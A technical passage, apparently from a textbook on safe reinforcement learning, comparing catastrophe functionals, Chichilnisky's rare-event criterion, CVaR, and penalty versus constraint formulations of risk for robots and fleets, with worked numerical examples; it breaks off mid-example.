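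Majumdar and Pavone raise a different doubt, about whether low-level robot control needs subadditivity and comonotone additivity. A humanoid robot might minimise the sum of two penalties, one for leaning its torso and one for looking away from a target. The robot can't do one of these tasks without the other, so it isn't clear what their separate risks would mean. They leave the question open and recommend the full set of axioms mainly for higher-level decisions, where a robot can spread its risks.

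Their case for the axioms also assumes that all costs are in money. Risk is then the deposit that a certification agency would demand, and most of the axioms are sensible rules for setting deposits. This works better for repairs and insurance claims than for deaths or permanent damage, which a deposit cannot undo.

Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) go further in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that useful risk functions need not be coherent or even convex. Their example is a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each fair bet and must stop when the money runs out. The risk is the probability of going bankrupt within k bets. A gambler with one dollar is in great danger, but the results vary little because the gambler can lose at most that dollar. A gambler with more than k dollars faces much more variable results but cannot go bankrupt within k bets. Limiting variance,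 VaR or CVaR would therefore target the gambler who is safe. The risk function fitted to simulated games in the paper is a non-convex bump.

The example is a good reason not to measure the spread of dollar winnings when the concern is ruin. It is a weaker argument against coherence, because the problem comes from the choice of loss. If L is 1 when the gambler goes bankrupt within k bets and 0 otherwise, the mean of L is the probability of ruin, and the mean is a coherent risk measure.

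## What is a catastrophe functional?

Catastrophe functionals come in three main forms. The two simplest are the probability of a catastrophic outcome and the expected size of the loss beyond a threshold. The third, from the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, gives weight only to events whose probability shrinks towards zero, and it is the only one of the three with its own axioms.

### Probability and expected excess

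Let c be the loss at which an outcome starts to count as catastrophic. The first two functionals are

P(L ≥ c) and E[max(0, L − c)].

The second functional, the expected excess, is the average amount by which the loss exceeds c, counting zero when it doesn't. Suppose c is 50. Plan A (a 1% chance of losing 100) is a hundred times worse than plan C (a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000) on the first functional. On the second, plan A is about half as bad, because its expected excess is 0.5 and plan C's is 0.995.

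The probability of passing the threshold is a reasonable choice if all the disasters are about equally bad. Otherwise it creates a poor incentive, because an agent that is certain to pass the threshold gains nothing by limiting the damage. The expected excess over the threshold grows with the loss, so the agent still gains by limiting it.

Neither functional is coherent:

| Property | Probability of catastrophe | Expected excess |
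|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Holds | Holds |
| Translation equivariance | Fails | Fails |
| Positive homogeneity | Fails | Fails |
| Subadditivity | Fails | Fails |
| Convexity | Fails | Holds |

Small examples with c = 50 show the failures. Adding a certain loss of 10 to plan A should raise its risk by 10, but the catastrophe probability stays at 1% and the expected excess rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. Doubling A's loss should double its risk, but the catastrophe probability doesn't change and the expected excess triples. Two certain losses of 30 each score zero on both functionals, but their sum is a certain loss of 60, which has a catastrophe probability of 1 and an expected excess of 10.

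The expected excess is convex because max(0, L − c) is a convex function of the loss L, so it is usually much easier to minimise than the catastrophe probability, which is not convex. For example, if the threshold c is between 0 and 50, a certain loss of 100 has a catastrophe probability of 1 and a certain loss of 0 has a catastrophe probability of 0. These probabilities average one half, but averaging the losses gives a certain loss of 50, which has a catastrophe probability of 1.

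The failure of subadditivity is the most likely to cause trouble in practice. If a catastrophe happens only when some activity causes one by itself, the total probability is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so a safety team can still set a separate limit on each activity's probability of catastrophe. These limits no longer bound the total probability when losses that are tolerable separately add up to an intolerable one, as when two drainage districts each release a harmless amount of water into the same river and together cause a flood.

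The other failures matter less, because a designer normally uses the functional as one term in a larger objective. With a penalty weight λ,

E[L] + λP(L ≥ c) = E[L + λ·1(L ≥ c)],

where 1(L ≥ c) equals 1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an ordinary average in which every catastrophic loss has grown by λ. Penalising the expected excess also gives an ordinary average, with losses counting more steeply beyond c. In both cases the agent is still maximising expected utility.

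The expected excess is closely related to CVaR, which is the minimum over z of z + (1/alpha)E[max(0, L − z)]. If the designer fixes z at c, this expression becomes c plus the expected excess multiplied by 1/alpha, which is never below CVaR. CVaR is coherent because z is chosen separately for each plan to minimise the expression.

### When can a rare event change a ranking?

Chichilnisky wanted a criterion that expected utility could not imitate. In her model a lottery x assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and a function u gives the utility of each outcome, always between −K and K. A ranking W is "insensitive to small-probability events" if, for any two lotteries x and y, there is a number ε > 0 such that

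W(x) > W(y) exactly when W(x') > W(y')

for all x' and y' that differ from x and y only on a set of states with probability below ε. In other words, someone could insert any catastrophe into a sufficiently rare event and the ranking would not change.

Her lemma is that expected utility is insensitive in this sense. Suppose the expected utility of x exceeds that of y by more than δ, and set

ε = δ/6K.

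Changing the outcome in one state shifts utility there by at most 2K. Changing x on an event with probability below ε therefore shifts its expected utility by less than 2K × δ/(6K) = δ/3, and the same bound holds for y. The gap between their expected utilities shrinks by less than 2δ/3, so x still has the higher expected utility.

For plans A and B, with losses capped at 10,000, this gives an ε of about 1 in 60,000. That is stricter than the true cut-off of about 1 in 10,000 because the proof uses a more conservative bound than these plans need. The lemma also holds only for lotteries with different expected utilities, although the definition, read literally, covers ties. Plans A and C have the same mean, so a small extra loss in an event of any positive probability breaks the tie.

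Chichilnisky showed in *The topology of fear* (2009) that insensitivity is equivalent to an older axiom, which Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity. In Arrow's example, someone who prefers one cent to nothing must still prefer the cent when it comes with a small enough chance of death. He conceded that this might sound outrageous at first. Under Chichilnisky's alternative, a person may accept a tiny risk of death for a billion dollars or a cancer cure, but refuse any risk of death, however small, for a cent.

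She supports this with an experiment described in *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans* (Chichilnisky, 2010). The experimenters offered people money to pick a pill at random from a pile containing one lethal pill. Some accepted once the pile was large enough, while others refused however large it was. The refusals fit her theory, but they also fit expected utility with a very large loss for death, because no finite series of piles can show that someone would refuse at every probability of death.

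### The three axioms and the theorem

Chichilnisky replaces the usual axioms of expected utility with three of her own:

1. W is linear and continuous in utility. Two lotteries count as close only if their utilities are close in every state, apart from states with zero probability in total.
2. W is sensitive to small-probability events, meaning that it is not insensitive in the sense above.
3. W is sensitive to large-probability events. This rules out rankings that stay the same however outcomes change on a bounded set of states, even one with nearly all the probability.

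Expected utility fails only the second axiom. Her 2000 paper says that it also fails the third, an error that *The topology of fear* corrects.

The theorem is that any ranking satisfying all three axioms has the form

W(x) = w E[u(x)] + (1 − w) Φ(u(x)), with 0 < w < 1,

where Φ is a purely finitely additive measure, explained below. In terms of losses, the agent minimises w E[L] + (1 − w) Φ(L).

The proof uses a standard result from functional analysis that every continuous linear function of bounded utilities splits into an ordinary integral and a purely finitely additive part. Both parts must be present, because W would be an expected utility and break axiom 2 without the finitely additive part, and would break axiom 3 without the integral.

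The axioms require W to respond to rare events, but not in any particular direction. If we reverse the sign of Φ, the axioms still hold, but the agent now favors disasters in the far tail. A designer would certainly want to rule this out, so monotonicity has to be an extra requirement. Chichilnisky's examples satisfy it.

### A measure with all its weight at infinity

Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive measure is only guaranteed to have this property for finite lists, and a purely finitely additive measure has no countably additive part.

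In Chichilnisky's main example, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Φ(L) is the limit of the loss as the number grows. Suppose state s is a storm of size s with probability 1/2^s, and a plan relies on a flood barrier that fails in every storm above size 10, causing a loss of 100. The probability of failure is 1 in 1,024 and the mean loss is about 0.1, but Φ(L) is 100. If Φ has a weight of 1%, the plan scores about 1.1.

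A stronger barrier that holds up to size 30 has about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. Its mean loss is almost zero, but its score is still about 1 because the limit hasn't changed. A certain loss of 1 also scores 1, so the agent would accept a certain loss of about 1 to eliminate the risk of failure, no matter how strong the barrier was.

Now suppose the barrier fails in storms of size 11 to 1,000,000 and causes no loss in larger storms. The probability of failure is almost the same as for the first barrier, but the limit is 0 and the score falls to 0.1. Φ gives no weight to a disaster confined to finitely many states, even if it is certain to happen. The first two functionals define a catastrophe by the size of the loss, whereas Φ depends only on the loss in ever rarer states.

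Φ also shows how countable additivity can fail. Each storm has measure 0, so the measures add up to 0, but the whole collection has measure 1.

Some losses have no limit as the state number grows, such as a loss that is 0 in odd-numbered states and 100 in even-numbered ones. Chichilnisky extends Φ to these losses using the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that a suitable extension exists but doesn't give a formula for it. In general, the theorem depends on the Axiom of Choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

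Chichilnisky also gives a seemingly explicit rule that assigns a set of states measure 1 if it contains every state beyond some point and 0 otherwise. This rule is not additive, because the odd-numbered and even-numbered states each get 0 but together get 1. An additive extension has to divide the weight between them, and the three axioms don't determine how. In *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States* (Chichilnisky, 2011), she accepts that the criterion may not be constructible and that in some cases no algorithm may exist for making the decision.

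### Does the theory fit real catastrophes?

Chichilnisky's papers do not contain the following three checks, but they need little beyond her definitions.

First, a ranking that is "insensitive" to rare events can still depend on them, because ε varies with the pair of lotteries. An event with a probability of one in a million and a loss of 10,000 adds 0.01 to the mean loss, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two plans whose means differ by 0.001. To ignore rare events altogether, a ranking would need a single ε that worked for every pair, and expected utility has none.

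The second check uses finitely many states, as in any simulation with a fixed list of scenarios. If ε is below the probability of the least likely possible state, say one in a million, no possible event is rare enough to alter, so every ranking that disregards impossible states is insensitive. Chichilnisky uses this argument to prove that expected utility is insensitive in this case, but she then calls the mean plus the worst outcome sensitive, although the same argument applies to it. She also offers a second definition, which allows only small changes to the outcome in the rare state. Those changes leave any continuous ranking unchanged, including the mean plus the worst outcome.

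She acknowledges that this finite version breaks her linearity axiom. For example, the utilities (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have a minimum of 0, but their sum, (1, 1), has a minimum of 1. Ericson and Kruse (2013), in *Preference Representations for Catastrophic Risk Analysis*, conclude that the finite version lacks the mathematical foundation of the infinite one. They consider the infinite version hard to apply beyond its general principles, because its proof is non-constructive and its second term usually has no explicit formula.

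Ericson and Kruse show how much the finite version can lower the value of a gamble. In their example, a person receives 12 with probability 99.5% and 0.5 otherwise, and an amount x has utility 1 − 1/x. Under expected utility, the gamble is worth the same as receiving 10.8 for certain. If half the weight goes to the worst outcome and half to expected utility, it is worth only 0.96. In terms of losses, this criterion is a weighted average of the mean and the worst case, so it is a coherent risk measure.

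The third check concerns Chichilnisky's power company. She says that maximising expected output while minimising the chance of a blackout satisfies all three axioms, and in 2011 she adds that it contradicts expected utility. But if T is output and λ is the weight on blackouts,

E[T] − λP(blackout) = E[T − λ·1(blackout)].

This criterion is an expected utility. If output runs from 0 to 100 and λ is 1,000, utility is always between −1,000 and 1,000. For two plans whose scores differ by 1, her lemma gives an ε of about 1 in 6,000. The criterion is therefore insensitive in her sense and fails her second axiom. It isn't an example of the theorem, though that doesn't make it a bad objective for a power company.

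The lemma also depends on bounded utility. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, a large enough loss in an event of probability ε can reverse any ranking. Expected utility then becomes sensitive to rare events without any finitely additive measure. Ericson and Kruse call the result a "tyranny of catastrophic risks", in which the worst imaginable outcome dominates every choice, however unlikely it is. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, asks whether ordinary, countably additive probabilities could address the same problems as Chichilnisky's theory. One precursor he identifies for the theory is the idea, which he traces to work from 1974, that willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophic risk may be undefined.

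### A limit on the worst loss

In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) say that using the criterion is equivalent to maximising expected utility subject to a limit on the loss in a catastrophe.

The proof they rely on is in *Avoiding Extinction* (Chichilnisky, 2009), which deals with generations instead of states. It maximises discounted utility subject to the constraint that utility in the distant future stays at or above some level. Chichilnisky adds points at infinity to the whole numbers by Stone–Čech compactification, then treats the result as a finite list whose last entry represents infinity. Ordinary constrained optimisation gives the constraint a Lagrange multiplier, which becomes the weight on Φ. But the compactified whole numbers form an uncountable set, so the finite argument doesn't prove the infinite result.

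One direction of the claim has a simpler proof. If a plan minimises E[L] + λΦ(L), no other plan can have a lower E[L] without a higher Φ, because such a plan would have a lower total. The plan therefore also minimises E[L] when Φ is limited to that plan's own value. The converse needs further conditions, for example on the shape of the set of available plans.

Chichilnisky wrote the 2009 paper partly to answer critics. Charles Perrings had argued that the criterion is hard to apply because nobody knows the right weight for its long-run term, and her Columbia colleague Peter Eisenberger had made a similar point for years. She replied that the weight equals the marginal utility of the resource at the point of extinction. This gives the weight a meaning, but a designer must set that limit before calculating the weight.

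A year later, she and Eisenberger called the weight "somewhat subjective" and worked through the example of an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction, which happens about once every 100 million years. At a discount rate of 3%, they put the expected loss at about $500 million, compared with about $65 trillion for catastrophic climate change. They then valued extinction at $600 trillion and gave it a weight of 1 in 100,000, which added $6 billion. They rejected a weight of one half because it would add $300 trillion and leave no money for anything else.

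Chichilnisky and Eisenberger conclude from these numbers that asteroid defence should receive about a tenth as much as climate protection. But $6 billion is about one eleven-thousandth of $65 trillion. At that ratio, if climate protection gets the $1.7 billion a year they cite, asteroid defence would get about $160,000, far less than the $3.9 million they say it already receives.

The $6 billion also doesn't depend on how often asteroids strike, whether every ten thousand years or every ten billion. The calculation uses the mean plus a fixed share of the worst case, as in the finite version, rather than a measure with its weight at infinity.

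### How the term relates to coherent risk measures

If Φ is also monotone and its total weight is 1, Φ(L) satisfies all four coherence axioms. In the storm example, if one loss is always at least as large as another, its limit is too. Adding 10 to every loss adds 10 to the limit, doubling every loss doubles the limit, and the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits. The full criterion, w E[L] + (1 − w) Φ(L), is also coherent.

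Like the limit superior, Φ lacks the Fatou property because it is unaffected by any loss confined to the first n states, however large n is.

Φ isn't law-invariant either. In the storm model, state 1 has probability one half, and the later states together have the other half. A plan that loses 100 only in state 1 has the same loss distribution as a plan that loses 100 only in the later states, but Φ is 0 for the first and 100 for the second. This is connected to Φ's lack of the Fatou property, which every law-invariant convex risk measure has, as Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre note in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026). An agent can't work out Φ from a record of its losses, however long, because it also needs to know which states produced them and what would happen in states it will never encounter.

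CVaR is law-invariant, but it is insensitive in Chichilnisky's sense. Suppose losses stay between −K and K, and someone changes L to L' on an event of probability ε. By subadditivity,

CVaR_alpha(L') ≤ CVaR_alpha(L) + CVaR_alpha(L' − L).

The difference L' − L is at most 2K on the event and zero elsewhere. In the dual representation, the opponent can multiply the probability of the event by at most 1/alpha, so the last term is at most 2Kε/alpha. Swapping L and L' gives the same bound in the other direction. If the CVaRs of two plans differ by δ, changing both plans on an event with probability below alpha × δ/(4K) cannot reverse their order.

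The worst case is sensitive, because adding a loss of 10,000 to plan B with any nonzero probability makes plan B worse than plan A on this measure.

EVaR is insensitive, but only barely. As an event's original probability ε goes to zero, the probability the opponent can give it also goes to zero, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/ε). The next table shows roughly how rare an event can be and still reverse the ranking of A and B when losses are between 0 and 10,000.

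| Measure | Preferred plan | Rarest event that can reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | 1 in 10,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | B | 1 in 11,000 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | A | 1 in 10^46 |
| EVaR at 5% | B | 1 in 10^176 |
| Worst case | B | No limit |

Chichilnisky's definition puts the first four measures in the same class. However, EVaR behaves much more like the worst case than like the mean for any event whose probability an engineer could plausibly estimate.

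## Should catastrophe be a penalty or a constraint?

A designer who has chosen a catastrophe functional can put it into the agent's objective in two ways. Let C(π) be its value under policy π, for example the probability of a catastrophe, and let L cover only ordinary losses such as time and fuel. The penalty form is

minimise E[L] + λC(π),

and the constraint form is

minimise E[L] subject to C(π) ≤ κ,

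where κ is a ceiling. The penalty weight λ works as a price: the agent accepts extra risk whenever it saves enough ordinary loss to pay for it. With a ceiling, no saving justifies going over, but the agent has no reason to reduce the risk further once it is under.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, or a fast route that gains 1 more unit of reward but has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The fast route adds 0.000099 to the probability of catastrophe, so the robot takes it unless the penalty weight λ exceeds 1/0.000099, or about 10,100. If the gain were 10, λ would have to exceed about 101,000.

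A risk ceiling of one in 100,000 rules out the fast route, however much the robot would gain from it. A ceiling of one in 5,000 allows both routes, so the robot would take the fast one for a gain of a thousandth. A designer who dislikes both results can combine the constraint with a penalty on risk below the ceiling.

### When do the two forms agree?

The link between them is the Lagrangian,

J(π, λ) = E[L] + λ(C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0.

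If a policy meets the ceiling, the bracket is zero or negative, and the largest J over all λ is E[L]. If the policy breaks the ceiling, J grows without limit as λ grows. So the constraint form is the same as choosing π to minimise the largest J.

The dual problem reverses the order by first finding the lowest J for each λ, then choosing the λ that makes this lowest value greatest. For a fixed λ, finding the lowest J is the same as minimising the penalty form, because λκ is a constant. The dual value is never above the constrained optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, the best constrained policy also minimises the penalty form at the best λ.

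*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the two forms agree when the loss and the functional are convex in the decision and a suitable multiplier exists. Without convexity, there may be no λ that works. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two paths and a 1% limit on the chance of failure. The table adds a third, middle path to this example.

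| Path | Expected cost | Chance of failure | Total at λ = 500 | Total at λ = 1,000 | Total at λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 20 | 0.5% | 22.5 | 25 | 30 |
| Middle | 17 | 1% | 22 | 27 | 37 |
| Quicker | 10 | 1.5% | 17.5 | 25 | 40 |

The middle path is the quickest one that meets the ceiling, but it never has the lowest total. The quicker path has the lowest total when λ is below 1,000, and the safer path does when λ is above 1,000. A designer who raised λ past 1,000 would therefore move the robot from a 1.5% chance of catastrophe straight to 0.5%, and could not tune λ to get 1%.

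If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the safer and quicker paths, its expected cost is 15 and its chance of failure is 1%, which is better than taking the middle path. Ono and colleagues prove that the saving from randomising always equals the duality gap, which is 2 here and 5 in their original two-path version. They also show that with one constraint, the agent never needs to mix more than two policies.

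Randomising also explains why the two forms usually agree for MDPs. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, on average. Expected loss and expected harm are both linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies that random policies can produce form a convex set. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this to turn a finite problem into a linear program, which has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly below the ceiling. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) gives a more general result and concludes that penalties and constraints give the same set of best trade-offs.

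That proof does not apply to agents that are not allowed to randomise, because their set of frequencies is not convex. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the result still holds for them under an extra assumption, roughly that no single random outcome has positive probability.

Choosing the path by coin toss may not be acceptable. On half its trips, the robot takes a path known to have a 1.5% chance of failure, and a passenger on one of those trips might not care that the average is 1%.

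### Why a zero gap may not be enough

At λ = 1,000, the safer and quicker paths tie at 25. The penalty form therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer an even split between them, even though λ is exactly right.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more striking example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third. If the weights on the two required regions are both below 1, the agent neglects those regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy gets the same score.

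They solve this by continually adjusting the weights while the agent acts and including them in the state. A region's weight rises as the agent falls behind on visiting it, until the agent switches to a policy that goes there. This meets the requirements on average over a long run, which is fine for patrolling a building. It is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because the agent may alternate between policies that are too risky and too cautious, and the first catastrophe may end the run.

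Under a CVaR ceiling, mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. Suppose one policy always loses 10, and another loses 100 with probability 0.5% and otherwise nothing. Both have a 5% CVaR of 10. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, the worst 5% consists of a 0.25% chance of losing 100 and a 4.75% chance of losing 10, so the CVaR is 14.5. The set of policies that meet a CVaR ceiling is therefore not always convex, even when randomised policies are allowed.

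*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses a Lagrangian to handle ceilings on CVaR and on the probability of a large loss. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody had shown an exact link between that method's CVaR Lagrangian and the original problem. It obtains one by fixing the threshold z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which turns the ceiling into an ordinary constraint on an average, and then searching over z. The result requires strictly feasible policies for a range of z around the best value. It applies CVaR to the rewards at individual steps, not to an episode's total, so it doesn't settle whether the link is exact for total loss.

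A duality gap can also appear when the ceiling must hold under the worst of several models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive and disappears only when the models coincide. Coherent risk measures are worst-case expected costs over a set of distributions, so results for average costs may not hold for them.

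### How large should the weight be?

Lam and Meesena's rule sets λ to about 1/p, where p is the probability of catastrophe at the optimum. This makes the penalty λp about 1, which is comparable to the expected loss when that loss is also around 1. If expected losses run into the thousands, λ has to be thousands of times larger to match them.

In the delivery example, the rule has two consistent answers. If the slow route is optimal, p is one in a million, so λ should be about 1,000,000, and at that weight the robot does choose the slow route. If the fast route is optimal, p is one in ten thousand, so λ should be about 10,000, which is just low enough for the robot to choose the fast route. The rule finds weights at which both terms matter, but they don't measure how bad a catastrophe is.

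Lam and Meesena also interpret λ as the multiplier for a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, which is a more useful interpretation in practice. A designer who decides to tolerate one catastrophe in 100,000 trips gets a starting weight of about 100,000, and the robot takes the slow route. However, gradient methods can work poorly with weights this large.

A penalty weight that works for one task may be badly wrong for another. Tetteh and Fleming used weights of about 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards were in the tens, and 20 to 30 for simulated locomotion, because rewards there were in the thousands. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searched for the largest weight that kept average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in a car navigation task and 30 in a similar task with a simpler robot.

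Most constrained learning methods adjust λ automatically:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ)),

where Ĉ is the latest estimate of the functional and η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ in this scheme as a learned price, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when it is safely under. The price can also oscillate, so some methods damp the updates.

Ramirez and colleagues compared this adaptive method with fixed weights on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude. None worked as a fixed weight, but 15 worked as the adaptive method's step size. The adaptive method reached 84% accuracy while meeting the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to meeting it. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found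 a good fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

This test is much easier for the adaptive method than a rare catastrophe would be. Suppose the ceiling is one in 100,000 and the robot is using the fast route. About 90% of batches of 1,000 trips contain no catastrophe, so λ falls after most batches even though the risk is ten times the ceiling. The updates are right on average, but λ rises only after the robot has had catastrophes, in a simulator or in the world.

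Ramirez and colleagues' strongest argument for constraints is accountability. An outsider can check whether an agent meets a stated ceiling and can see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning. They still prefer penalties for quantities that have no clear threshold, where a ceiling would divide acceptable from unacceptable too sharply. By that test, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone probably calls for a ceiling, and scratched paintwork for a penalty.

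### What should the ceiling limit?

From here on, L is the harm the designer wants to limit, such as the number of time steps a robot spends in hazardous areas. The table compares three policies under a budget of 25 per episode. The first policy is Tetteh and Fleming's example from the opening section.

| Policy | Mean | Chance of exceeding 25 | CVaR at 10% | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one episode out of 10, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
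| Always 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 2,000 in one episode out of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.1% | 20 | 2,000 |

A ceiling of 25 on the mean allows all three policies. A chance constraint that L exceed 25 with probability at most 10% also allows all three because, like VaR, it doesn't depend on how far L goes past the limit. A ceiling of 25 on CVaR excludes the first policy but not the third. Only a ceiling of 25 on L in every episode excludes both.

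The CVaR ceiling always implies the corresponding chance constraint. CVaR is never below VaR, so if CVaR_alpha(L) ≤ c, then VaR_alpha(L) ≤ c, and by the definition of VaR

P(L > c) ≤ alpha.

The first policy shows that the converse is false. For losses that are never negative, a CVaR ceiling also limits how likely the larger losses can be. When t is greater than c, losses above t contribute at least t × P(L > t)/alpha to CVaR, so

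P(L > t) ≤ alpha × c/t.

With c = 25 and alpha = 10%, the probability of a loss above 250 is at most 1%, and the probability of a loss above 2,500 is at most 0.1%. This limits severity, but the limit is loose if a single loss of 2,500 would be unacceptable.

To enforce a ceiling on every episode, the agent has to know how much of its budget is left. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units should act more cautiously than one in the same place that has used none. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, it starts at the full budget d and changes by

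z_{t+1} = z_t − (harm at step t).

Once z falls below zero, a large fixed cost n replaces the agent's usual task cost at every step. Because the budget is part of the state, standard learning algorithms still apply, and one policy can learn to handle several budgets.

Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty n for overspending grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which the penalty is infinite. Any finite n is still a penalty rather than a constraint, so the agent may overspend if the gain is large enough. Tracking the budget z helps most when harm builds up gradually, because z gives no warning if a single step can cause the whole catastrophe. If every available policy has some chance of catastrophe, however small, no policy satisfies the constraint, and an infinite penalty would leave the agent unable to rank the policies.

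*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) switches between two objectives during training instead of weighing reward against harm. The agent learns to increase reward while an upper bound on tail risk stays within its limit, and learns only to reduce harm when the bound exceeds that limit. But the risk measure treats all episodes that go over budget as equally bad, so a loss of 26 counts the same as a loss of 2,000.

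### One cycle of a planner

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, describe a planner for a robot among moving obstacles. It aims to prevent the robot from entering a gap that is clear now but will soon close. In each cycle, the robot:

1. observes its surroundings and updates the probabilities of several simple models of how the obstacles move, such as standing still, giving way or moving aggressively;
2. samples a set of possible futures from those models;
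3. simulates each candidate velocity in every sampled future, recording its progress towards the goal and its worst risk along the way;
4. scores each candidate by its average progress minus λ times the CVaR of its risk;
5. passes the best candidate through a safety filter, which checks clearance over the next few moments and can substitute another velocity;
6. moves, observes the result and starts again.

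Suppose the robot samples 20 futures, with alpha set to 10% and λ to 0.5. Driving through a doorway gives 5 units of progress, with a risk of 10 in two futures and 0 in the rest. Waiting for a clearer path gives 3 units, with a risk of 1 in every future. Both options have an average risk of 1, so a planner that used averages would choose the doorway. But the doorway's CVaR is 10, so it scores 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, while waiting scores 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

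The calculation is only as good as the sampled futures. With 20 samples per cycle, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in only about 0.2% of cycles. A planner that compares many candidates may also favour those whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger.

Han and Zhu's score is a penalty, so there is always a best candidate, even if all are terrible. With a ceiling, there may be no qualifying candidate. Suganda and Hu (2026) address this case in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*. Their robot adds up a CVaR-based risk score for every obstacle and every step of its current plan. If the total exceeds a budget, the robot looks for a different speed or corridor that fits within it. If nothing fits, it takes the candidate with the lowest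 total risk.

This is a better default than taking the candidate with the most progress or quietly raising the ceiling, but the least risky option on a bad list can still be very dangerous. The designer should include a tested fallback in the list, such as pulling over or handing control to a person, and have the agent report when it has broken the ceiling. Stopping is not always safe, for instance on a railway crossing, so the planner also needs to check that a fallback will still be available later before it commits to a plan.

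### Risk per step, per episode and per fleet

A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe means little until the designer says whether it covers each step or the whole plan. If each step is safe with probability p and the steps are independent, all T steps are safe with probability p^T. A 99.9% guarantee per step therefore leaves only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. *Constraint-Generation Policy Optimization (CGPO)* (2024) calculates the required probability per step from the desired probability for the whole plan. For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, each step must be safe with a probability of about 99.999%.

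The same arithmetic applies to episodes. The fast delivery route has a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per trip, so over 10,000 independent trips the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Over 10,000 trips, the slow route has about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe. A company that wants to keep the total risk at 1% therefore needs a ceiling of about one in a million per trip. If it later makes a million trips, even the slow route has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

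With a penalty, by contrast, the break-even λ does not depend on the number of trips. Over 10,000 trips, the fast route gains 10,000 and adds 0.99 to the expected number of catastrophes, so the break-even λ is still about 10,100. This makes sense if each catastrophe adds the same amount of harm. If the first one would be irreversible for everyone, the designer should care about the probability of at least one catastrophe, and has to set the limit for the whole fleet over its lifetime.

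A designer can divide a fleet's risk budget among trips without assuming the trips are independent, because the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Suganda and Hu use the same bound to add risk across steps and obstacles, but their budget covers only one plan. If a robot gets a new 1% budget with each plan, the bound on its total risk reaches 100% after a hundred plans and is no longer useful.

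Dependence between failures still affects how bad the result can be. Suppose 10,000 robots run the same software and make one trip each, with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per trip. If their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, but rarely more than three. If the risk comes entirely from a flaw they all share, there is a 0.01% chance of 10,000 catastrophes at once. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 in both cases. A ceiling on the fleet's probability of any catastrophe is easier to meet with the shared flaw. A ceiling on the CVaR of the fleet's total is easier to meet with independent failures, because the 5% CVaR of the number of catastrophes is about 3.5 for independent failures and 20 for the shared flaw.

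## How can the objective stay consistent over many steps?

An agent acts many times before an episode ends, and it usually learns something between actions. If its objective is the average loss, a plan that has the lowest average at the start still has the lowest average from every situation the agent may reach. But an agent that minimises CVaR may later prefer to abandon its plan, even if it has only encountered situations the plan already covered.

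### A plan the agent will not follow

Suppose an agent minimises the 10% CVaR of its total loss. It has an 8% chance of landing in a bad state, where it loses 100. Otherwise it reaches a good state, where it chooses between a certain loss of 5 and a 1.5% chance of losing 20.

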